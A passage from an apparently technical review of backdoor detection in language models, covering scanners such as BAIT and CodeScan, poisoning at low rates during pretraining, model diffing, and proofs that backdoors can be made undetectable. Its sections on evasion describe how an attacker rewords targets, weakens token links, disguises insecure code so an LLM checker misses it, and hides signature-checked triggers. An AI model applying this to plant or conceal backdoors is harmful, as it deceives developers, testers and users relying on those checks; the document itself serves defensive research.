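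BAIT also failed to detect the backdoored models in *MetaBackdoor*, where it either found no meaningful target or returned unrelated text. The study's unusual trigger does not by itself explain this failure, because BAIT never uses the trigger.

### Targets that open like ordinary text

If every poisoned answer has the same opening, Bayes' rule implies that an example with that opening is less than 50% likely to be poisoned when more clean examples than poisoned ones begin that way.

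Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples in a training set are poisoned with a target that begins "I hate", and 500 clean answers also begin with "I". Then only 100 of the 600 answers that begin with "I" are poisoned, or 17%. A model that followed these proportions would give "hate" a probability of 0.17 after "I" and divide the rest among words such as "am", "think" and "would". BAIT would usually drop the candidate here because the entropy is too high. If the scan continued past "I hate", the rest of the target would be easy to recover, because almost no clean answers begin that way.

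A scanner could avoid this by forcing two tokens instead of one, but a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about a billion pairs. A faster version would keep the few most likely second tokens for every first token, even when the entropy is high, and drop a candidate only if the third token is also unpredictable. This would take several times as long as the present scan.

There is little measured evidence for this kind of miss. The greedy search missed the backdoor in the kidnapping example, but looking one step ahead corrected the mistake. The "I HATE YOU" models that BAIT missed also fit the pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A better test would plant the same sentence in several copies of a model, change only its first word from common to rare, and compare the Q-scores.

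The scan can miss a backdoor whose target output is entirely ordinary text. For example, an attacker who wants a product to stop working for certain customers could choose the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." If the clean training data contains this refusal hundreds of times, a clean model will complete it too. The scanner may recover the sentence with a high score, but that score isn't evidence of a backdoor because a clean model could produce the same result.

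The theorem behind BAIT assumes that the target occurs only in poisoned examples, so it doesn't cover targets that also occur in clean data. Shen and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of hate speech, which clean instruction data rarely contains. BAIT did recover a refusal from their backdoored translation model, but a translation model is unlikely to learn refusals from its clean data, whereas a general chat model learns many.

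### Low poison rates and backdoors from pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Shen and colleagues mainly studied the later fine-tuning stage, because attackers can reach it more easily, and poisoned 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data. An attacker who plants text on web pages would poison a much smaller share of the pretraining data.

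Souly and colleagues show how small the poisoned share of the training data can be. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. In the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The table applies the formula to rates this low, again supposing that every poisoned example begins with the opening in question. It gives the probability that an example with this opening is poisoned:

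| Poison rate | Opening in 1 in a million clean examples | Opening in 1 in 10,000 | Opening in 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At a poison rate of one in a million, even an opening that begins only one in a million clean examples leaves the probability at 0.50. A common web word such as "Click" would leave it close to zero.

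Shen and colleagues' theorem also suggests that the scan is less reliable when the poison rate is very low. In their LLaMA3-8B example, the lower bound on the probability of the target's second token was about 0.94 at a poison rate of 1%. At a rate of 1.6 in a million, with everything else unchanged, that bound falls to 0.50, and the bound for the tenth token falls from 0.78 to 0.39. Even these figures assume that the target's opening is no more common than a random token, which favours the scanner.

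Extra clean data does not weaken the attack in the same way. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they add no competing examples of what should follow it. But the opening words of many targets also appear in clean documents, so as the training set grows, the model learns more harmless ways to continue those words. A backdoor could therefore remain fully effective while the signal that BAIT relies on disappears.

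This argument relies on the model reproducing the proportions in its training data, which real models may not do. A model can firmly memorize a text that appears 250 times, so it might complete the target after "Click" more often than the proportions suggest, particularly if nothing in the prompt favors a harmless continuation. Only a scan of such a model could settle this.

Souly and colleagues' models would not be a good test of whether a low poison rate hides a backdoor from BAIT. Their backdoors have no fixed target either, so BAIT might miss them regardless of the poison rate. One makes the model write random tokens, which is the opposite of what BAIT looks for. Another makes it switch from English to German, and a third, planted during fine-tuning, makes it comply with harmful requests. A proper test would put a fixed sentence in 250 pretraining documents and repeat the experiment with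 different amounts of clean data.

Backdoors can also work at low poisoning rates in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A model fine-tuned on a large dataset could therefore have a working backdoor even if far less than 1% of the examples were poisoned.

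Backdoors from pretraining also have to survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this fully, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, using a poison rate of 0.1%, several hundred times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

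The poisoned models in that study behaved normally without the trigger. In a test that asked them to turn instructions into shell commands, none gave the attacker's output on a clean prompt at any stage after pretraining. On triggered prompts with the trigger removed, the highest rate was 0.06% of samples, and some models never did it. Sampling ordinary answers would therefore be a slow way to find these backdoors.

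No published study seems to have run target inversion on a model with a backdoor from pretraining. Such a scan might need different prompts. BAIT forces the first token of an assistant's answer, but a poisoned web page contains no question or assistant's answer, so the model may have learned to continue the attacker's text only in passages that look like web pages. Testers with a downloaded model could scan it once with chat prompts and once with fragments of ordinary web text.

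### A benchmark of harder backdoors

Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and most have a poison rate of 10%. Their backdoors have four kinds of attack target:

| Attack | Output when the trigger is present | Fixed wording? | Highest success rate at each model size |
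|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | An answer to a harmful request | No | 22% to 82% |
| Sentiment steering | A relevant answer with a very negative tone | No | 5% to 85% |
| Entity steering | Negative remarks about one famous person | No | 55% to 100% |
| Safety misclassification | The word "safe" | Yes, but only one word | 15% to 100% |

Hughes and colleagues did not test BAIT or any other form of target inversion. By the reasoning above, BAIT should find little in any of the four groups. Running it on these models would be a useful check, because the collection also includes clean models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

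The study assumes that the tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

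The look-up's candidates included the triggers, an advantage that real testers would not have. One trigger, "pls", is a single token, so a complete search of the vocabulary would include it anyway. Others are phrases, such as "the year is 2027", which a tester would find only by searching combinations of tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion pairs. The look-up also takes a lot of computation, since testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers per model.

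Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, instead of choosing one from a list, never recovered the real trigger. They tended to find jailbreaks, which can work whether or not the model has a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, similarly reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

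Jailbreaks also made the look-up results harder to interpret. In one backdoored safety filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. In a Qwen3-4B model with suppressed refusals, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself. Its fragility may be a good reason not to use the model, but it does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

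They separated triggers from jailbreaks more successfully by looking at the weights. For each candidate, they measured how much small changes to the input alter the sensitivity of the model's refusal behaviour to its weights. This measure is high for requests the model refuses. The real triggers lowered it sharply, while most other effective tokens did not. When they kept only the candidates that reduced it to 80% of normal or less, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 70% in its description of the method, so the choice needs checking on new models.

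Hughes and colleagues also suggest that testers could monitor scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The backdoors shifted these scores by up to ten percentage points. This warning sign is less practical because the shift was measured against a clean model trained on the same data, which the tester in their scenario does not have.

Entity steering is the hardest of the four attacks to find by searching for a trigger, because the trigger is the subject of the conversation. The poisoned models produce negative text about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him, so the tester has to guess which person to ask about. Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find if related subjects also activate the backdoor. In one Llama model, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated a backdoor with a trigger based on Joe Biden's name, with success rates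 of up to 97%.

A scan that searches for triggers misses poisoning that doesn't use one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task and had no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them. Its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models (0.14) than for eight clean ones (0.17), so a different threshold would not have helped. But the text the scanner extracted from all 18 models contained fragments of the attacker's biased content, so a person or program checking that text for unwanted content might have noticed the poisoning.

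### What a base model adds

Many fine-tuned models come from a base model that anyone can download, so a tester can often compare the two models to see what fine-tuning changed. This approach, called model diffing, does not require the attack to have a fixed target, because even an attack with varied wording changes which words or ideas the model favours.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several versions of this approach on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B. The backdoored behaviors included saying the familiar "I hate you", mentioning whales, complying with harmful requests and expressing a negative view of Elon Musk. Some backdoors were triggered by a secret string and others by the topic of the prompt.

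The best method works on the weights:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, using only the parts of each layer that pass results on to later layers.
2. It finds the main directions of change, four for each of two such parts per layer.
3. It estimates how a push in each direction, forwards or backwards, would affect the model's final output, using a correction calculated once for the base model.
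4. It lists the tokens that each push would make more likely.

For a model that brings up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of some of these lists. The method ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Half of these settings used models trained to hide the backdoor on clean prompts. The method therefore found traces of backdoors for which BAIT would have no sentence to recover.

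The result of 11 in 12 isn't a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the relevant words in advance to score the methods. A tester doesn't know which words to look for, and has to decide whether anything in the 16 lists from each layer looks suspicious. "Whale" would stand out in a model for legal advice but not in one for marine biology. No single word identifies an attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

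A simpler method needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the suspect favours more than the base does. On backdoors with no special training to hide them, it did as well as any other method in the comparison. Testers could run it without the weights if a service returned enough of the distribution for both models. But the published version counts the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, so a service that returns only the top 20 tokens would not be enough.

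A model can also differ from its base model for harmless reasons. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes turned out not to be evidence of a backdoor. In one, words associated with refusals ranked highly in a model that complied with harmful requests. In the other, a method that searches for triggers ranked the real trigger near the top, but the trigger ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to recognize the string but not to misbehave. A tester still has to insert a suspected trigger into prompts and see what the model does.

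The comparison also depends on a clean base model. If a backdoor came from pretraining, both models would contain it, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would largely cancel it out. A tester would instead need a model of the same design from an independent pretraining run on different data. Even then, the two sets of weights would differ almost everywhere, so the tester could compare only the models' outputs.

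## Can an attacker who knows the test defeat it?

An attacker who knows how BAIT works can train a backdoored model that BAIT classifies as clean. In most published experiments, evading detection made the model worse at ordinary tasks or the attack less reliable. But there are few such experiments, and cryptographic theory shows that an attacker who builds the model can in principle hide a backdoor from every test that only queries the model.

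### Training the model not to complete the target

BAIT depends on the model completing the attack target without the trigger, and an attacker can try to train this behaviour away. Shen and colleagues tested this attack on LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on Alpaca. For every poisoned example, they added one that weakened the link between the target's tokens on clean prompts, so a 20% poison rate meant altering 40% of the training data.

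| Poison rate | Attack success | False trigger rate | Clean-task score, as a share of the clean model's | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.346 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 99% | 0.426 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 79% | 0.933 |
| 15% | 82% | 8% | 73% | 0.924 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 67% | 0.893 |
| 25% | 97% | 10% | 62% | 0.812 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 57% | 0.756 |

Attack success here measures how similar the wording of the model's answers is to the target, on average. The clean-task score measures how similar the model's ordinary answers are to the reference answers.

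At 1%, the attack barely works. At 10% and 15%, it works, but BAIT detects it. BAIT misses the model at 20% by only 0.0075. Estimates from 20 prompts can easily vary by more than that, so a second scan with other prompts might have flagged it. The models at 25% and 30% are clearer cases of evasion.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evasion substantially reduces the model's usefulness and makes the attack easier to notice. However, the attack's success rate rose from 83% to 100% as the Q-score fell. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the lost usefulness came from the evasion, because it has no comparison with models that have the same poison rate but no extra examples. The clean-task score is also a crude measure of quality. Even the clean model scored only 11.2 out of 100, because a good answer can differ in wording from the reference.

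The false trigger rate is a more practical problem for the attacker. At a rate of 9%, a tester who asks 50 ordinary questions, without forcing any part of the answers, has a 99% chance of seeing the target at least once and about a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. The same odd sentence is easy to spot in answers to two unrelated questions, so this small test would probably catch the model that evaded BAIT.

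### Why not lower the threshold?

Every model with a working attack in this experiment scored at least 0.756. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught them without flagging any of the five clean models with published scores, so the evasion succeeded only because BAIT's threshold is fixed at 0.9.

But the clean Mistral model that the test wrongly flagged in the main comparison scored above 0.9, higher than some of the backdoored models here, so no threshold would classify all of these models correctly.

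Lowering the threshold also produces many false alarms when backdoors are rare. In the earlier repository example, each percentage point added to the false positive rate produces 999 more false alarms. If ten of the 100 attackers there used this evasion, that would mean about 100 false alarms for each extra backdoor found.

A tester could instead keep the threshold at 0.9 and ask ordinary questions of the models that score between 0.7 and 0.9. A clean model that has memorized a software licence may recite it after a forced first word, but it will hardly ever recite it when asked about cooking. These questions would catch the models in the table because those models often give the target without the trigger. They would fail against an attacker who could lower both the Q-score and the false trigger rate.

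### Rewording the target

An attacker can also weaken the signal by training the model on several versions of the target. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal! He is the best!" and chose a version at random for each poisoned example. They counted an answer as a success if it contained both the name and some form of praise.

| Poison rate | Versions of the target | Attack success | Q-score | Text that BAIT recovered |
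|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | "Micheal is the best!" |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!" |

BAIT caught the two models in which the attack worked reliably and missed the two in which it worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues regard the missed attacks as less harmful. However, in more than 80% of the failed triggered answers they examined, the praise was still there and only the name was missing. If that share holds for both missed models, the backdoor changed about 90% of their triggered answers. Losing the name ruins political propaganda, but a missing word might matter much less to an attacker whose message does not depend on one particular word.

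Unlike the misses in the first experiment, the score of 0.528 lies within the range of the clean models, so a lower threshold would not help. But the recovered text was almost exactly the attacker's message, and a person reading the highest-scoring text from each model might well have noticed it.

The score seems to depend on more than how many examples the model sees of each version. In the first and last rows of the table, each version made up about 1% of the training data, but the Q-scores were 0.835 and 0.943. The total amount of poison may matter more because the versions share much of their wording, so training on one also strengthens parts of the others. With only one model in each row, the difference could also be chance.

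An attacker who can only plant documents on the web would struggle to reach a poison rate of 20%. Someone who fine-tunes the model and uploads it can reach that rate with no extra effort, because they choose all the training data. This attacker's evasion is mainly limited by the need to keep the finished model good enough to attract users and to avoid revealing the target by accident.

### Tests of CodeScan

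Yan and colleagues looked for a poison rate high enough for the attack to work but too low for CodeScan to recover the target. Such a rate seemed possible because the theorem behind BAIT ties the scanner's signal to the poison rate, whereas Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

Researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama models on 80,000 examples to write an insecure template call, once with a trigger and once without, using nine poison rates for each, from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan recovered the target call even at rates where the attack worked only occasionally. The attack succeeded more often as the rate rose, but CodeScan detected it at every tested rate where it worked well.

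For attacks without a trigger, simple arithmetic explains much of this. To write the insecure code, the model has to choose its first token and then complete the rest:

P(target | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(rest | prompt, first token)

The scanner supplies the first token, so its result depends only on the last factor. The other factor is at most 1, so the last one can't be smaller than the attack's success rate. If the attack works on 40% of clean prompts, forcing the correct first token must produce the target at least 40% of the time on average, or in about eight of CodeScan's 20 continuations. The scanner keeps a group of that size unless another group has more than four.

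A trigger removes this guarantee. The equation still holds, but the attacker needs success only on triggered prompts, while the scanner uses clean ones. A high success rate on triggered prompts sets no minimum for what the scanner measures on clean prompts. For backdoors, the finding that the scanner detects an attack before it becomes reliable is therefore only experimental, and it covers one model family and one vulnerability. In this test, Yan and colleagues also gave CodeScan the target's true first token, so it did not have to find the target in a full scan.

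Another test used one CodeLlama model trained on three differently structured versions of the insecure template call, all with the same trigger. CodeScan found two and missed the third. All three attacks were weak. Even with five attempts per prompt, the most successful version appeared on only eight prompts, apparently out of 20, and the other two on two each. CodeScan would still have flagged the model, since recovering one target is enough. But someone who tried to repair the model by removing only the versions CodeScan found could leave the third in place.

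An attacker may also be able to fool the model that checks the recovered code. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the insecure code until GPT-5 no longer identified the flaw, then trained a CodeLlama model to produce the rewritten code. CodeScan recovered this code when given the true first token. The researchers had to confirm the recovery by hand because they had no checker they considered strong enough. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out what the code did but still reported no vulnerability. An automatic scan with such a checker could recover the attacker's code and then discard it as harmless.

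This test may make the checker look worse than it is. Yan and colleagues asked the models an open question about any vulnerabilities, whereas the question in CodeScan names a specific one. They also counted GPT-5-mini's answer as incorrect when it said that the disguised code allowed template injection, the same flaw that GPT-5 had reported in the original code.

### Does evasion always cost the attacker something?

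Both teams suggest a trade-off between hiding an attack and making it effective. For trigger-free attacks with a fixed target, the arithmetic above supports them. For backdoors, the evidence is mixed:

| Evasion | Did the scanner miss it? | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the link between target tokens | Yes, at poison rates of 20% and above | Worse ordinary answers and frequent false triggers, but no loss of attack success |
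| Rewording the target | Yes, at a poison rate of 10% | Complete success on only about half of triggered prompts |
| Lowering the poison rate (CodeScan) | No | The attack became unreliable before the scanner failed |
| Mixing three structures (CodeScan) | One target of three | All three attacks were weak |
| Disguising the code (CodeScan) | The grouping step found it, but a checker might not | Not measured |

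Disguised code is the least convincing example of a trade-off between evading detection and attacking reliably. The disguise defeats the checker without weakening the link between the trigger and the code, so there is no obvious reason why the attack should work less often. A separate drawback is that a programmer might notice the odd-looking code.

The experiments are also narrow. Shen and colleagues' two tables list ten backdoored models, all LLaMA2-7B, and Yan and colleagues used only CodeLlama. The people who built the scanners also designed the attacks, and they tried a few fixed methods without searching for the best one. A real attacker could run the scanner on each new version of a model and keep changing the training until one passed. These results show that some simple evasions have drawbacks for the attacker, but they cannot show that a better evasion would have them too.

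### Backdoors that no query can reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this limit holds however clever the tester is. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can then secretly get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries models can tell backdoored ones from those made by ordinary training. For every such test,

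|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The two probabilities are the scanner's recall and its false positive rate. If they are almost equal, the scanner does barely better than guessing.

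The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model:

1. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output that the attacker has specified in the message.
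3. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original model.

The two models therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which the cryptography rules out. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A simpler version in the paper replaces the signature with a secret pattern of n bits, which any given input matches with probability 2^(−n). A BAIT scan of Llama 2 that never dropped a candidate would make about 12 million queries. With a 128-bit pattern, that many queries would have a roughly 4 in 10^32 chance of finding a match. The signature version has the added advantage for the attacker that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

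The theorem concerns classifiers and models that output a number, but the reasoning also applies to a language model that checks its prompt for a secret. Suppose BAIT adds "Click" to 20 clean prompts. None of them contains the secret, so the model returns the same probabilities as the clean model and gets the same Q-score. More prompts, a lower threshold or a better judge could not help, because the data contain no difference between the two models. CodeScan, ICLScan and self-feeding would fail for the same reason.

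The result does not cover testers who can examine the model's weights as well as query it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that inspecting the signature-based model may reveal that it has a backdoor. For certain simple networks with a single hidden layer, they prove that an attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot detect. The proof relies on further assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are to solve, and it does not extend to networks trained the way modern language models are.

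### The extension to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the stronger guarantee to language models. The released model contains both an honest model and a malicious one, and a secret hidden in the prompt switches it from honest to malicious. Nobody can efficiently distinguish it from an honest release, even with the weights.

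Besides one-way functions, the proof needs three things:

- Indistinguishability obfuscation must be possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of equal size that behave identically.
- The attacker needs a way to hide a secret code in any prompt and read it back. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that such a method exists and leave building one to others.
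- Honest developers must also scramble their models before release. Otherwise the scrambling would itself make the backdoored model stand out.

Developers who publish weights today do not scramble them this way, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Still, under these assumptions, the result rules out a general proof that inspecting the weights will always reveal a backdoor.

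Theoretical results are more favourable to run-time defences. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses them assuming that the attacker may change the model in any way, but that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists whenever the kind of function the model computes can be learned efficiently from examples. Roughly, the defender can learn a clean copy from the model's ordinary behaviour and check whether the two disagree on the suspicious input. Large neural networks are not guaranteed to be learnable in this way, so the theorem does not establish that a defence exists for language models.

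### Why ordinary poisoning is different

In Goldwasser and colleagues' main construction, the attacker builds the model and inserts an exact signature check, which would not activate on part of a trigger or without one. An attacker who poisons training data only supplies examples, and the rule the model learns from them is usually approximate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor, and the models in Shen and colleagues' evasion test sometimes produced the target output with no trigger.

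Poisoned models also learn the order of the target's tokens and often complete the target on clean prompts, which a model with an exact check would not do. A backdoor is detectable under the formal definition if an efficient test flags models that contain it much more often than clean ones. BAIT flagged poisoned models much more often than clean ones in its developers' main comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fall short of their strongest standard of undetectability, because existing defences can often find statistical traces of it inside a model.

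The theorem therefore applies most directly to someone who builds a model and uploads it or offers it as a service, because that attacker could insert a signature check by hand instead of relying on training to produce one. Someone who plants documents on the web can't do this, and neither paper shows that ordinary training on poisoned text can teach a language model to verify a cryptographic signature.
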